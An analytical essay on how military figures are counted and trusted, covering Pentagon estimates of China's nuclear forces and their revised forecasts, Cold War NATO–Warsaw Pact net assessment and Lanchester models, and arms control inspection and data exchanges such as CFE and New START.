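| Intercontinental missiles | 400, with 550 launchers |
| Aircraft carriers | Two in operation and a third on sea trials; nine planned by 2035 |
| Military spending in 2024 | $304–377 billion, or 32–63% above the official budget |
| Satellites able to gather intelligence | More than 500 |
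| Military aircraft entering Taiwan's air defence zone | 2,771 in 2024, up from about 1,703 in 2023 |

The Pentagon said in 2020 that China's navy had about 350 ships and submarines and was the world's largest, according to The China Project's *Pentagon says China’s building more nuclear missiles, navy is world’s biggest* (2020).

The missile figures come from *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026). Schneider, who is a former Pentagon official and works at the National Institute for Public Policy, thinks the Pentagon understates the Chinese threat. If China has 550 launchers but only 400 missiles, at least 150 launchers must be empty. If all the empty launchers are among the 320 new silos, about 170 of those silos hold missiles, which is consistent with the Pentagon's "more than 100".

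Specialists disagree even about how the published table has changed. Schneider finds the same number of intercontinental launchers as a year earlier, while Korda finds 50 more and cannot tell whether the Pentagon counts launchers that China is still building. Newer figures came in April 2026, when the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Congress that China had 3,450 missiles of all ranges. These included 550 intermediate-range DF-26s, 50 more than a year before, according to The Washington Times (2026).

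The satellite figures show why missing definitions matter. In one passage, the Pentagon says China had more than 359 reconnaissance satellites in January 2024. In another, it reports that China launched 67 during 2024 and finished the year with more than 500, although 359 plus 67 is only 426. The second passage refers to satellites "capable" of reconnaissance, which may be a wider category, but the Pentagon defines neither term.

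### What the Pentagon says about AI

The Pentagon gives some numbers for AI inputs but none for AI capability. It judges that progress on language models by Chinese companies and universities in 2024 "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models, but it does not say how large the gap was or which tests it used.

The numbers in the report concern chips. It states that DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that Huawei used shell companies to obtain around two million logic dies, the computing part of its Ascend chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Adding these figures together would require a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, and a die is not yet a working chip. The report gives no national total, but it concludes that a shortage of advanced chips still held back China's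 AI sector in 2024.

The Pentagon was unimpressed by much of the military AI that China advertised. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Chinese companies displayed aircraft and drones with AI features that its report describes as either aspirational or modest. Other drones that supposedly used AI to navigate still generally needed people to pilot them, set their targets beforehand or give them extensive instructions.

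A yearly report is also slow for tracking AI. The Pentagon published its account of 2024 AI developments at the end of 2025, and by July 2026 people in Washington were arguing about Kimi K3.

### Six editions of warhead forecasts

The Pentagon first published a number for China's warheads in 2020, and it has forecast their growth in every edition since:

| Edition | Warheads China had | Forecast |
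|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| 2021 | – | Up to 700 by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035, at the current pace |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2020 forecasts were much too low. The Pentagon expected China to take up to ten years to double its nuclear stockpile, but by the Pentagon's own count China did so in about two. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (2020), the American military also expected China's intercontinental missiles to increase from about 100 to about 150. The figure in the Pentagon's 2025 report is 400. The three silo fields that independent researchers found in 2021 probably explain much of the error.

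In November 2021, the Pentagon predicted that China's nuclear stockpile would grow roughly fivefold by 2030. Fourteen months earlier, it had predicted that the stockpile would at least double. An American official acknowledged that the new projection exceeded "the pace and the size" of the earlier one, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command.

The Pentagon's forecast that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035 was conditional. It began "If China continues the pace of its nuclear expansion", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon: Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Exceeds 400 Warheads*. ABC News dropped the condition from its headline, "China to Have 1,500 Nuclear Warheads by 2035". The Pentagon has neither repeated nor withdrawn the number since 2022. In December 2024 a defence official said that China would probably keep growing its force "in line with the previous estimates", according to Arms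 Control Today's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*.

These forecasts may rely less on secret knowledge than they seem to. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) suspect that the Pentagon simply extends recent growth into the future. The Pentagon's published counts support this suspicion. They rose from about 210 warheads at the end of 2019 to 500 in May 2023, or roughly 85 a year. At that rate, the count would reach about 1,070 at the start of 2030 and 1,490 at the start of 2035, very close to both forecasts.

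Growth in China's stockpile has since slowed, though a straight-line projection is a reasonable first guess. The Pentagon acknowledges the slowdown but still considers China "on track" for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 from about 620 at the end of 2024, China would have to add between 63 and 76 a year, depending on whether "by 2030" means the end or the beginning of that year. The latest independent estimate rose by only 20 in a year. The forecast of up to 700 by 2027 looks within reach, but China would have to speed up again to meet the one for 2030.

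The Pentagon has also changed how it describes the warheads it counts. It called them "operational" in 2020, 2022 and 2024 and "deliverable" in 2021, and in 2025 it referred to a "stockpile". Kristensen and colleagues object to "operational" because China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimated 290 warheads for late 2019, but about 215 if it left out those for bombers and for weapons not yet in service. Different counting rules could therefore explain nearly all of the gap between 290 and the Pentagon's "low 200s". Outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon has since widened its rule, and if it has, some of the growth in the table comes from the change in counting.

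### How Beijing responds

Chinese officials attack the report every year. After the 2022 edition, foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that China had shown "utmost restraint" and kept its nuclear forces at the minimum its security required. After the 2024 edition, Beijing urged the United States to "stop fabricating false narratives" and correct its "erroneous perception of China".

These objections concern China's motives more than the count. A government can hold 600 warheads and sincerely call that the minimum, since neither Beijing nor Washington has defined how many a minimum deterrent needs. Zhang (2026) develops this argument further in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. He accepts that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, but argues from Chinese sources that its size has always depended on which country the leadership sees as the main adversary. On this reading, China is building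 its arsenal against the United States as it once did against the Soviet Union, and is not necessarily seeking parity.

At least once, in 2020, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily cited the Pentagon's estimate, pointing out that it was smaller than the "many more than 300" warheads that some American politicians had claimed. This is a weak form of acceptance, because the newspaper quoted a number that helped its case and did not have to confirm it.

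### Checking a total without a method

Outsiders can test the Pentagon's warhead total only by making their own estimate, which is partly guesswork. In early 2025, Kristensen and colleagues reached a total of 600 only by assuming that China had already made 132 warheads for weapons not yet in service.

Another assumption would have produced about the same total. The researchers assigned nuclear warheads to only 100 of China's 250 DF-26 launchers. Assigning one to every launcher would have brought the total to 618. They thought this excessive for a missile that can also carry conventional explosives, but nothing the Pentagon publishes rules it out. The two versions describe quite different forces, one with many warheads waiting for new long-range missiles and the other with many more aimed at targets in Asia.

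The Pentagon's spending estimate is similarly hard to break down. The report lists the items it adds to China's official budget, including the armed police, provincial security, veterans and research, but gives no amount for most of them. Readers therefore have to accept or reject the whole range, which is $73 billion wide, whereas with SIPRI's estimate they can reject one addition and keep the rest.

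Despite this, analysts in many countries use the report because it contains information they cannot find elsewhere. An article in The Strategist's *China military watch* (2021), from an Australian institute, based its discussion of Chinese nuclear forces on the 2021 edition. Korda, who often disputes the Pentagon's interpretations, calls the report a valuable addition to public information. The 2025 edition confirmed which Chinese missiles correspond to several American code names. It also disclosed that China had fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which had received very little public attention. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), a summary on China scholar Andrew Erickson's website, adds that the report lists some removals of generals and admirals that had not been public before.

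### Whether the Pentagon inflates the threat

The Pentagon has an obvious reason to make China look strong, since the Congress that receives the report also funds the Pentagon. The Nation's *A Pentagon Report on China Fuels a Military Spending Frenzy* describes how hawks in Congress seized on the figure of 1,500 warheads in late 2022, just before both chambers authorized the next Pentagon budget. But Congress works on that bill for most of the year, so a report published two weeks before the votes can only have had a limited effect on it. Kristensen and colleagues argue more broadly that official American statements can reflect worst-case thinking instead of the most likely case.

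Two older American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, more than twice what the Pentagon reported in 2020. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded America's nuclear forces, told senators in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". China did outpace the Pentagon's 2020 forecast, but not these two.

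The record since 2020 fits less well with the charge that the Pentagon inflates the threat to frighten Congress. Its first published warhead count was lower than the independent one, which embarrassed Trump administration officials, who were arguing that China's buildup made it essential to bring Beijing into arms control talks. The National Interest's *The Pentagon's Annual Report on China's Military Just Dropped* (2020) concluded that the figure undercut their "threat inflation". The Pentagon has also lowered its range for Chinese military spending, reported slower warhead production, and discussed Chinese weaknesses at length, including corruption that left some missile silos with faulty lids.

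Schneider believes the bias now runs the other way. He calls the 2025 edition "threat deflation" and blames Chinese disinformation, "deep state" analysis or both, but offers no direct evidence of either. He mainly argues that warhead production cannot have slowed while China was filling its silos. But China could have made the warheads earlier, as Kristensen and colleagues had already assumed, or put missiles in the silos while keeping their warheads in storage.

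Schneider also cites the analyst Richard Fisher's projection that China will have 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. At 2.9 kilograms of plutonium each, even the lower number would require more than 18 tonnes, six times what the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates China has for weapons. Designs that use more uranium would need less plutonium, but the Pentagon's caution is easier to defend than Fisher's projection.

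Diplomacy gives the government another reason to soften its language. The 2025 edition appeared while President Trump was seeking better relations with Beijing. In the preface, the Pentagon wrote that relations were stronger than they had been in many years and that the United States did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’* described this as bringing the report into line with the president's strategy. Despite the friendlier tone, the Pentagon kept its main forecast of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 and still described a "historic military buildup".

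American officials seem less careful with numbers outside the report. In October 2025 the nominee to lead the Air Force said that China could have 1,500 warheads within about five years, 50% more than the 1,000 the Pentagon had forecast for 2030. The Washington Times (2025) misdated the Pentagon's forecast to 2035, which made the difference look larger. Because the Pentagon had published its forecast, anyone could compare the nominee's figure with it and correct the newspaper's mistake.

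## Counting weapons versus assessing a military balance

Two governments can agree on every figure in a data exchange and still disagree about who would win a war. Critics call comparisons that only add up each side's weapons, troops or money "bean counting". Net assessment goes further by comparing how two forces would perform against each other, given their training, geography, supply and plans.

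American analysts argued over the two approaches throughout the 1980s, when they had to judge whether NATO could stop a Warsaw Pact invasion of West Germany. In March 1988 the Heritage Foundation's *Checking Soviet Armor's Threat to NATO* reported that the Soviet Union alone had more than twice as many tanks as all of NATO. Three months later the Congressional Budget Office agreed that the Pact had more tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles, but considered it nearly impossible to predict a war's outcome from such figures. It cited a review by Senator Carl Levin, *Beyond the Bean Count*, which compared the alliances on 13 factors and found NATO equal or better on seven.

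Quality could also favour the Pact. The Soviet army had begun to cover its tanks with small explosive boxes that disrupt an incoming missile. The analyst Phillip Karber thought this could weaken 95 percent of the antitank missiles carried by NATO's infantry, even though the number of tanks and missiles on each side stayed the same.

### Division equivalents

In the 1970s the US Army developed a compromise between a bare count and a full study, by weighting each weapon according to its judged value in combat. Analysts gave every weapon an index that compared it with a standard weapon of the same kind. They then gave each kind of weapon a weight for its importance in battle. A division's score is

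score = Σ *nᵢ* × *qᵢ* × *wᵢ*

where *nᵢ* is the number of weapons of type *i*, *qᵢ* is the quality index and *wᵢ* is the weight. Dividing the score by that of an American armoured division gives the number of armoured division equivalents. SIPRI's TIV also puts unlike weapons on one scale, but it starts from production cost.

Here is the sum for an imaginary division, with invented values:

| Weapon | Number | Quality index | Weight | Score |
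|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 0.9 | 60 | 16,200 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 250 | 0.8 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Artillery | 130 | 0.8 | 75 | 7,800 |
| Total | | | | 32,000 |

If an American armoured division scores 40,000, this division is worth 0.80 division equivalents. If analysts then decide that the tank has better armour than they thought and raise its index from 0.9 to 1.1, the division's score rises from 32,000 to 35,600, or 0.89 equivalents. An army with 50 such divisions would gain 4.5 division equivalents without receiving any new tanks.

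The method was useful for comparing ways to spend money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that buying more modern weapons for American ground forces would cost about $48 billion up to 2008 and would lower the ratio of Pact to NATO forces by only 2 percent at 60 days after the Pact began to mobilize. An additional American division would achieve the same reduction for $41 billion. Weapons that could strike Soviet reinforcements far behind the front would cost about $50 billion and lower the ratio by 11 percent, as much as five extra armoured divisions would. This implies that NATO would have had about 40 division equivalents by then, because going from 40 to 45 lowers the ratio by 11 percent. The office also warned that the long-range weapons were still in development and might not work.

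The scores spread throughout the Defense Department, but officials gradually abandoned them because the scoring was subjective, according to the Dupuy Institute, an American group that studies combat statistics. The Army's staff college still used a version in 1999 to estimate force ratios, then stopped updating its tables in the early 2000s.

### Four scholars and one front

The main academic dispute ran in the journal *International Security*, and The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2018) lists the articles. John Mearsheimer opened it in 1982 with *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*. He relied on a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength where it tries to break through. He examined force ratios, the few routes through West Germany that suited a large armoured attack, and how NATO had spread its forces along the border.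 He concluded that the Warsaw Pact lacked the superiority needed for a quick victory.

The rule applies to one part of a front, so an overall ratio is not enough to judge whether an attacker could break through. Suppose NATO has 40 division equivalents spread evenly over eight sectors, and the Pact has 48, a lead of 1.2 to 1. The Pact can get a 3-to-1 advantage in one sector by putting 15 against NATO's five, and still have 33 to face the other 35. If it does the same in two sectors, it has only 18 left to face 30. In theory, the Pact could therefore break through in one sector, but the outcome depends on how soon NATO notices and moves its reserves.

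In *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, Barry Posen (1984) used a model to compare the forces each side would need along the front with those it could supply as losses mounted and the front lengthened. He measured forces in division equivalents and varied the assumptions about losses and rates of advance. He concluded that NATO could probably prevent a breakthrough.

Four years later Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, argued that the two sides' ground forces were roughly equal. NATO spent relatively more on command and logistics, while the Pact put more of its effort into front-line weapons. A weapon count leaves out the benefits of NATO's support spending, and adjusting for them can easily change the result. If the Pact had 60 division equivalents and NATO had 40, a judgement that better support made each NATO division 50% more effective would bring them level.

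Joshua Epstein also thought that NATO had the means to fight the Pact to a stalemate, but he rejected Mearsheimer's rule. He objected that attackers had often won with less than a threefold advantage and sometimes lost with more. *Dynamic Analysis and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (1988) instead simulated a war day by day, with a defender that could give ground to reduce its losses. Mearsheimer replied in 1989 that the rule was a rough guide to breakthrough battles, and criticised Epstein's model.

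Eliot Cohen, who had served in the Pentagon's net assessment office as a reserve officer, criticized all three optimists in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988). He thought they had paid too little attention to Soviet doctrine, surprise and the politics of an alliance that had to decide together when to mobilize. The last objection was the most damaging, because Posen's finding of rough equality depended on what he called "reasonable mobilization assumptions". If NATO's governments delayed mobilization by a week, the divisions counted in his table would not be at the front.

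In *An Unfavorable Situation*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Thomson (1988) shared Cohen's pessimism about NATO's position. Thomson criticized people who merely said the balance was better than others believed, calling this "analytically without content". Much later, Kenton White argued in *Military Strategy Magazine* that Mearsheimer and most of his contemporaries had neglected NATO's actual plans, doctrine and force structure.

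The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 without a war, so nobody learned who was right. The optimists quantified their case more carefully, but most of its precision came from the model rather than from evidence about how the armies would fight.

### How quality reverses a numerical lead

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester had published a simple model of such trade-offs in 1914. Suppose every surviving weapon on each side can fire at the enemy, and destroys enemy weapons at a constant rate. If Red has *R* weapons and Blue has *B*, then

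d*R*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*

where *b* and *r* are the effectiveness of one Blue and one Red weapon. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *rR* d*R* = *bB* d*B*. It follows that *rR*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so Red wins if *rR*² is larger than *bB*² at the start. This is Lanchester's square law. A side's strength depends on the effectiveness of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number.

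Give Red 1,200 tanks and Blue 1,000. Red's lead of 1.2 to 1 is worth 1.2², or 1.44, so Blue wins if its tanks are more than 1.44 times as effective:

| Effectiveness of a Blue tank (Red = 1) | Winner | Winner's tanks left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Red | 663 |
| 1.3 | Red | 374 |
| 1.6 | Blue | 316 |
| 2.0 | Blue | 529 |

Raising the estimate of Blue's effectiveness from 1.3 to 1.6, an increase of less than a quarter, changes the predicted outcome from a clear Red victory to a clear Blue one. Few people could use peacetime evidence to justify choosing one estimate over the other.

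Under Lanchester's square law, a heavily outnumbered side needs much more effective weapons to win, because the advantage required rises with the square of the numerical ratio. In the rival tank counts of 1988–89, the Warsaw Pact led NATO by 1.9 to 1 on its own figures and by 3.1 to 1 on NATO's. If tanks had fought only tanks, NATO's would have had to be 3.8 times as effective to win by the first count and 9.8 times by the second.

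Real battles rarely meet the square law's conditions. Hills, forests and range prevent most weapons from firing at most of the enemy. Armies retreat, receive reinforcements or surrender long before one side has nothing left, which is why Epstein wanted a model in which the defender could withdraw. The square law also assumes aimed fire. If both sides fire blindly into an area, each side's losses depend on its own density as well as on the enemy's numbers, and the comparison becomes *rR* against *bB*. Blue's tanks then need to be only 1.2 times as effective as Red's. If they are 1.3 times as effective, Red wins under the square law but Blue wins under this linear one.

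Other factors can outweigh a numerical lead. Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and military historian, derived multipliers for such factors from past battles. According to the Dupuy Institute, his 1977 model multiplied an army's combat power by about 1.10 for minor surprise and 2.24 for complete surprise, with the effect fading over three days. On that scale, an army outnumbered two to one would briefly be stronger if it achieved complete surprise.

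In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, Paul Davis (1988) concluded that a war's outcome would depend on scores of factors, so an analyst should explore many combinations of them instead of trusting one simple model. This advice is sound, but it gives a defence minister a range of possible outcomes instead of the single number a tank count provides.

### Andrew Marshall's office

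The Pentagon had a small office for assessing military balances, the Office of Net Assessment. An essay by Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, traces the office to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger (CNAS, 2025). It reported to the secretary on the state of the military competition with the Soviet Union, the trends in it, and each side's advantages and weaknesses. Andrew Marshall, its first director, stayed until January 2015.

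Marshall's method began with asymmetries, or differences in how the two sides had organised themselves. The American bomber force, for instance, gave the Soviet Union a reason to spend heavily on air defences, which could not be used to attack. A table comparing American and Soviet bombers would not show this effect. Marshall cared more about trends over at least a decade than about totals for one year, and also about how each army intended to fight.

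His office wanted to know how the Soviet side judged the balance, since Soviet leaders would decide whether to attack by their own calculations. Soviet planners evidently had weighting problems too. In August 1976 the CIA (1976) circulated a text, apparently translated from Soviet military literature, on comparing large ground units. It calls for a simple assessment of the balance, then an allowance for differences such as range, armour and rate of fire, and finally a method quick enough for staffs to use in operations. Soviet planners who used different weights from American ones could reach a different ratio for the same divisions, and the Soviet ratio mattered more for deterrence, even if it was wrong.

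Most of the office's conclusions stayed secret. The New York Times (2025) quotes an article in which Cohen recalled that some of the office's products "went to only one or two consumers". He also described Marshall's assessment of the standoff in Central Europe as iconic, yet most of the people who argued about that balance had no access to it. The Times adds that the office took on high-risk research that sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results.

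On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to close the Office of Net Assessment, reassign its staff and cancel its contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025) mentions a claimed saving of more than $20 million a year, a tiny sum for the Pentagon. Krepinevich urged Hegseth to reconsider. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and increase the risk of miscalculation. In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget and a lower rank.

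### What happened in two wars

Iraq was formidable by the usual counts in January 1991, and newspapers routinely called its army the fourth largest in the world. Epstein used his model to forecast between about 3,000 and 16,000 American casualties, including roughly 1,000 to 4,000 dead. Iraqi forces killed or wounded about 600 Americans, of whom fewer than 150 died, so even his lowest casualty forecast was about five times the actual number.

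Weighting the weapons and simulating the fighting still did not produce an accurate forecast. The model could represent better weapons, but it could not adequately represent Iraqi units that failed to post sentries or dig in properly. Stephen Biddle, another participant in the NATO debate, later argued that American technology was so devastating because the Iraqis made such mistakes. If he was right, nobody could have predicted the outcome by scoring weapons and skill separately and multiplying the two.

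Marshall's office has a better claim to have noticed the technology. It took seriously the Soviet military writers who had argued for years that precise long-range weapons, linked to sensors, would transform conventional war. After the war it commissioned Krepinevich to assess the change. But a view about a trend, even a correct one, is much vaguer than a casualty forecast and so harder to prove wrong.

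The opposite error preceded Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In early February General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops never took the city and had withdrawn from the area around it by early April. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, concludes that Russia proved weaker than commonly believed.

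Whether counting failed in this case depends on which troops are counted. Russia had about 900,000 active personnel to Ukraine's 200,000, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. But the United States estimated that Russia had assembled at most 190,000 for the invasion. By that count Russia had no numerical lead, even before Ukraine called up its reservists. Anyone who applied the 3:1 rule to the assembled force should have doubted that Russia could conquer the whole country quickly.

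The same rule would have wrongly predicted a Russian victory at Kyiv. In a 2022 report for the Royal United Services Institute, Zabrodskyi and colleagues put the Russian advantage north of the city at 12 to 1, but the attack failed. According to the Wikipedia entry on Mearsheimer's article, *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, writers have nevertheless used it uncritically, especially since Ukraine defended its cities. The failed attack shows that a large local advantage does not guarantee success, though one case cannot refute a rule about what attackers normally need.

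Before the invasion, Posen and the IISS had begun a similar argument about whether European countries could defend themselves against Russia without American help. Defense Priorities reviews this argument. *European Military Autonomy* (Posen 2025) advises European planners to start from "bad-case assumptions", including a Russia that recovers sooner and more strongly than its poor performance in Ukraine suggests. An army's performance in one war is evidence of its ability at that time, but it may improve as it learns.

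### The case for counting

Net assessment addresses a better question than weapons counts do, but rivals can't easily negotiate over its results. In a paper for *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988), a volume from GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, Leonard Sullivan and colleagues wrote that two alliances with different histories could have no single "balance", only different perceptions of one. NATO had no accepted method for weighting forces even among its own members. Soviet negotiators had proposed trading their tanks for Western aircraft at a rate of between 20 and 40 tanks per aircraft. The Pact's declared surplus of 28,780 tanks would have been worth 1,439 aircraft at the lower rate and 720 at the higher one, and no inspection could have shown which rate was fair.

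Negotiators also disregard quality because neither side accepts the other's weaknesses as permanent. Sullivan and colleagues expected Soviet negotiators to assume that NATO would modernise all its old M60 tanks. They expected Western negotiators to refuse to believe that the Pact might go to war short of ammunition or without the full cooperation of its allies. Each side would therefore count the other's equipment as if it worked perfectly.

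Two inspectors who apply the same rule for counting tanks will get the same total. Posen and Cohen both knew the military balance in Europe well, but they assessed it differently. Governments can also share a count while giving the weapons their own weights. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of a CFE Treaty* (1990) used division scores to calculate how the proposed limits would affect the balance of ground forces. Moscow did not need to accept those scores, because the treaty would limit tanks, not division equivalents.

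The choice of what to count should therefore depend on the purpose of the count. Sullivan and colleagues doubted that any set of equal numbers could produce lasting parity, but thought that a narrower count could help to prevent a surprise attack. They suggested including only equipment that was useful for invading the other side and that an army could commit to combat within perhaps 10 to 30 days. To estimate who would win a longer war, they wanted to add reserves, stocks, industry, training and command, but they expected arms control to cover almost none of these.

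## Why some of these numbers were believed and others were not

Rivals worked most readily with figures they had defined together and could inspect, but Russia has stopped supplying those figures. The table compares the cases, with separate rows for New START, American warheads and Chinese warheads.

| Case | Agreed counting rules | Second source for each figure | Inspection | Published method | Unbroken series | Independent publisher | Used by the state described | Fate |
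|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Russia stopped in 2007 | No | Yes | Russia left in 2023; NATO members suspended it |
| Vienna Document | Yes | Partly | Yes, but few visits | Yes | Russia stopped after 2022 | No | Yes | Continues without Russia's data |
| New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Russia stopped in 2023 | No | Yes | Expired in 2026 |
| UN Register | Loose | Sometimes | No | Yes | Many gaps | No | Sometimes | Continues |
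| SIPRI on Chinese spending | No | For some items | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known case | Continues |
| SIPRI's TIV | No | For some deliveries | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | By Britain | Continues |
| Estimates of US warheads | No | Official totals, later | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has its own figures | Continue |
| Estimates of Chinese warheads | No | For some launchers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but relies on Pentagon figures | No known case | Continue |
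| Pentagon report on China | No | Rarely | No | No | Yes, but wording changes | No | Once, by a state newspaper | Continues |
| NATO–Pact net assessments | No | Rival studies | No | Partly | No | Some | No | No war tested them |

The three inspected exchanges broke down when Russia withdrew its consent, while the outside estimates, which need nobody's consent, all continue. Ten rows are too few to establish much about causes, especially when one government is behind all three breakdowns, so it helps to compare cases that are alike in most respects.

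### Inspection, method and a later check

The CFE Treaty and the UN Register define a tank the same way, but only the treaty had inspectors. Fewer than 2 percent of the early CFE inspections led to a dispute, whereas importers confirmed only one in 15 of the Register's export entries for 2017. Inspection doesn't explain all of this difference, since delivery dates also cause mismatches in the Register and governments face no penalty for a careless entry.

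The CFE Treaty is a cleaner test, because Russia remained a party after 2007 but no longer admitted inspectors. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) had to draw on a separate exchange, the Global Exchange of Military Information, for data on Russian equipment. Russia's entries in that exchange listed many weapons in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The weapons had almost certainly come from two Russian units, but the department could only say what would follow "if this information is accurate", because Russia would not let anyone visit the units' home bases to check what had left.

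SIPRI and the Pentagon give similar figures for Chinese military spending, but only SIPRI shows how much it adds for each item. This breakdown has made arguments among foreign analysts narrower and more useful, though it has not persuaded Beijing to adopt SIPRI's total. A number can also be widely used without a published method. Analysts rely on the TIV even though SIPRI does not publish its unit values, and they rely on the Pentagon's warhead count because China does not publish one.

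The same researchers produced the warhead estimates using much the same methods, but only the American estimates could later be compared with official totals. They matched closely, which is good evidence that the researchers were careful but much weaker evidence for their Chinese figure, which relies on assumptions about silos that remain untested.

### Accuracy, acceptance and effect

A "trusted" number may be one that is right, one that a rival accepts, or one that somebody acts on. These often come apart.

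In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The finding was correct, but the United States invaded anyway. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* attributes this partly to political interest in an invasion. The agency's reputation in Washington had also suffered because inspectors had missed much of Iraq's earlier programme.

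Azerbaijan's declaration was accurate enough to show that it was violating the CFE Treaty. For January 2010, Azerbaijan reported over 300 more tanks and artillery pieces than the treaty allowed, according to the U.S. Department of State. Other governments accepted the figures and complained, but Azerbaijan kept the weapons.

Accepted figures can also make a rival feel less secure. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports that in January 2007 NATO's CFE members declared 61,281 treaty-limited weapons and Russia declared 23,266. Both totals were below the overall limits, but NATO had 2.6 times as many weapons as Russia. Graef reports that in June, Russia demanded a cut in the total that NATO members could hold. Russia objected to the balance, so a more accurate count would not have resolved its objection.

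Effects on policy are harder to trace. In 2007 the former Polish diplomat Michael Wyganowski told Arms Control Today that without Russian data and limits, European military planners would have to alter their "assumptions". This suggests planners were using the data, but it doesn't show what they would have bought without it. A figure with no published method can also influence politics, as the $700 billion estimate of Chinese spending did in Washington.

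### How disclosure can expose a state

Two rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, and inspectors could in principle catch any cheating. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why states seldom make such agreements. Their answer is that disclosure sufficient to prove compliance may also help a rival to attack. Suppose state A wants to be sure that state B is not arming:

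1. B may gain by arming in secret, so A will accept a deal only if it is likely enough to catch B.
2. If A's own satellites and spies are good enough, B need not admit inspectors and a deal is possible.
3. If they aren't, B must open its bases, where inspectors may also learn about guards, weak units and empty depots.
4. This knowledge makes an attack more rewarding for A. Beyond some point A would rather attack than keep the deal, so B will not open up that far.
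5. If A needs to see more than B can safely show, there is no deal.

In the model, B will not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

where τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *k* is its cost. *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished, *S* is what the two sides together save through a deal, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what B risks losing, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

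Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states are dividing something worth 10. Without a deal, A attacks and gets 6, B gets 2, and the fighting destroys the other 2, so *S* = 2. A newly armed B would get 8, so *G* = 6. If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and *k* = 0.18, A must have at least a 37.5 percent chance of detecting an attempt to arm. If A's satellites provide only a 25 percent chance, B must admit inspectors, and the outcome depends on how much the inspectors would help A in a war. Under the model's condition for B's safety, they can raise A's payoff from attacking from 6 to at most 7.

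| What A gains and B loses in a war for each extra 10 points of detection | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | At least 42% | Up to 75% | Yes |
| 0.5 | At least 58% | Up to 45% | No |

A now needs more than 37.5 percent because inspections leave B weaker in a war, which gives B more to gain from new weapons.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most persuasive case. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and captured recordings show Iraqi leaders discussing the danger. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof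 that Iraq still had weapons.

The argument also fits the period between the world wars. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed "dangerously low" stocks. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in open view, so the limits needed no inspectors. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for narrower inspections.

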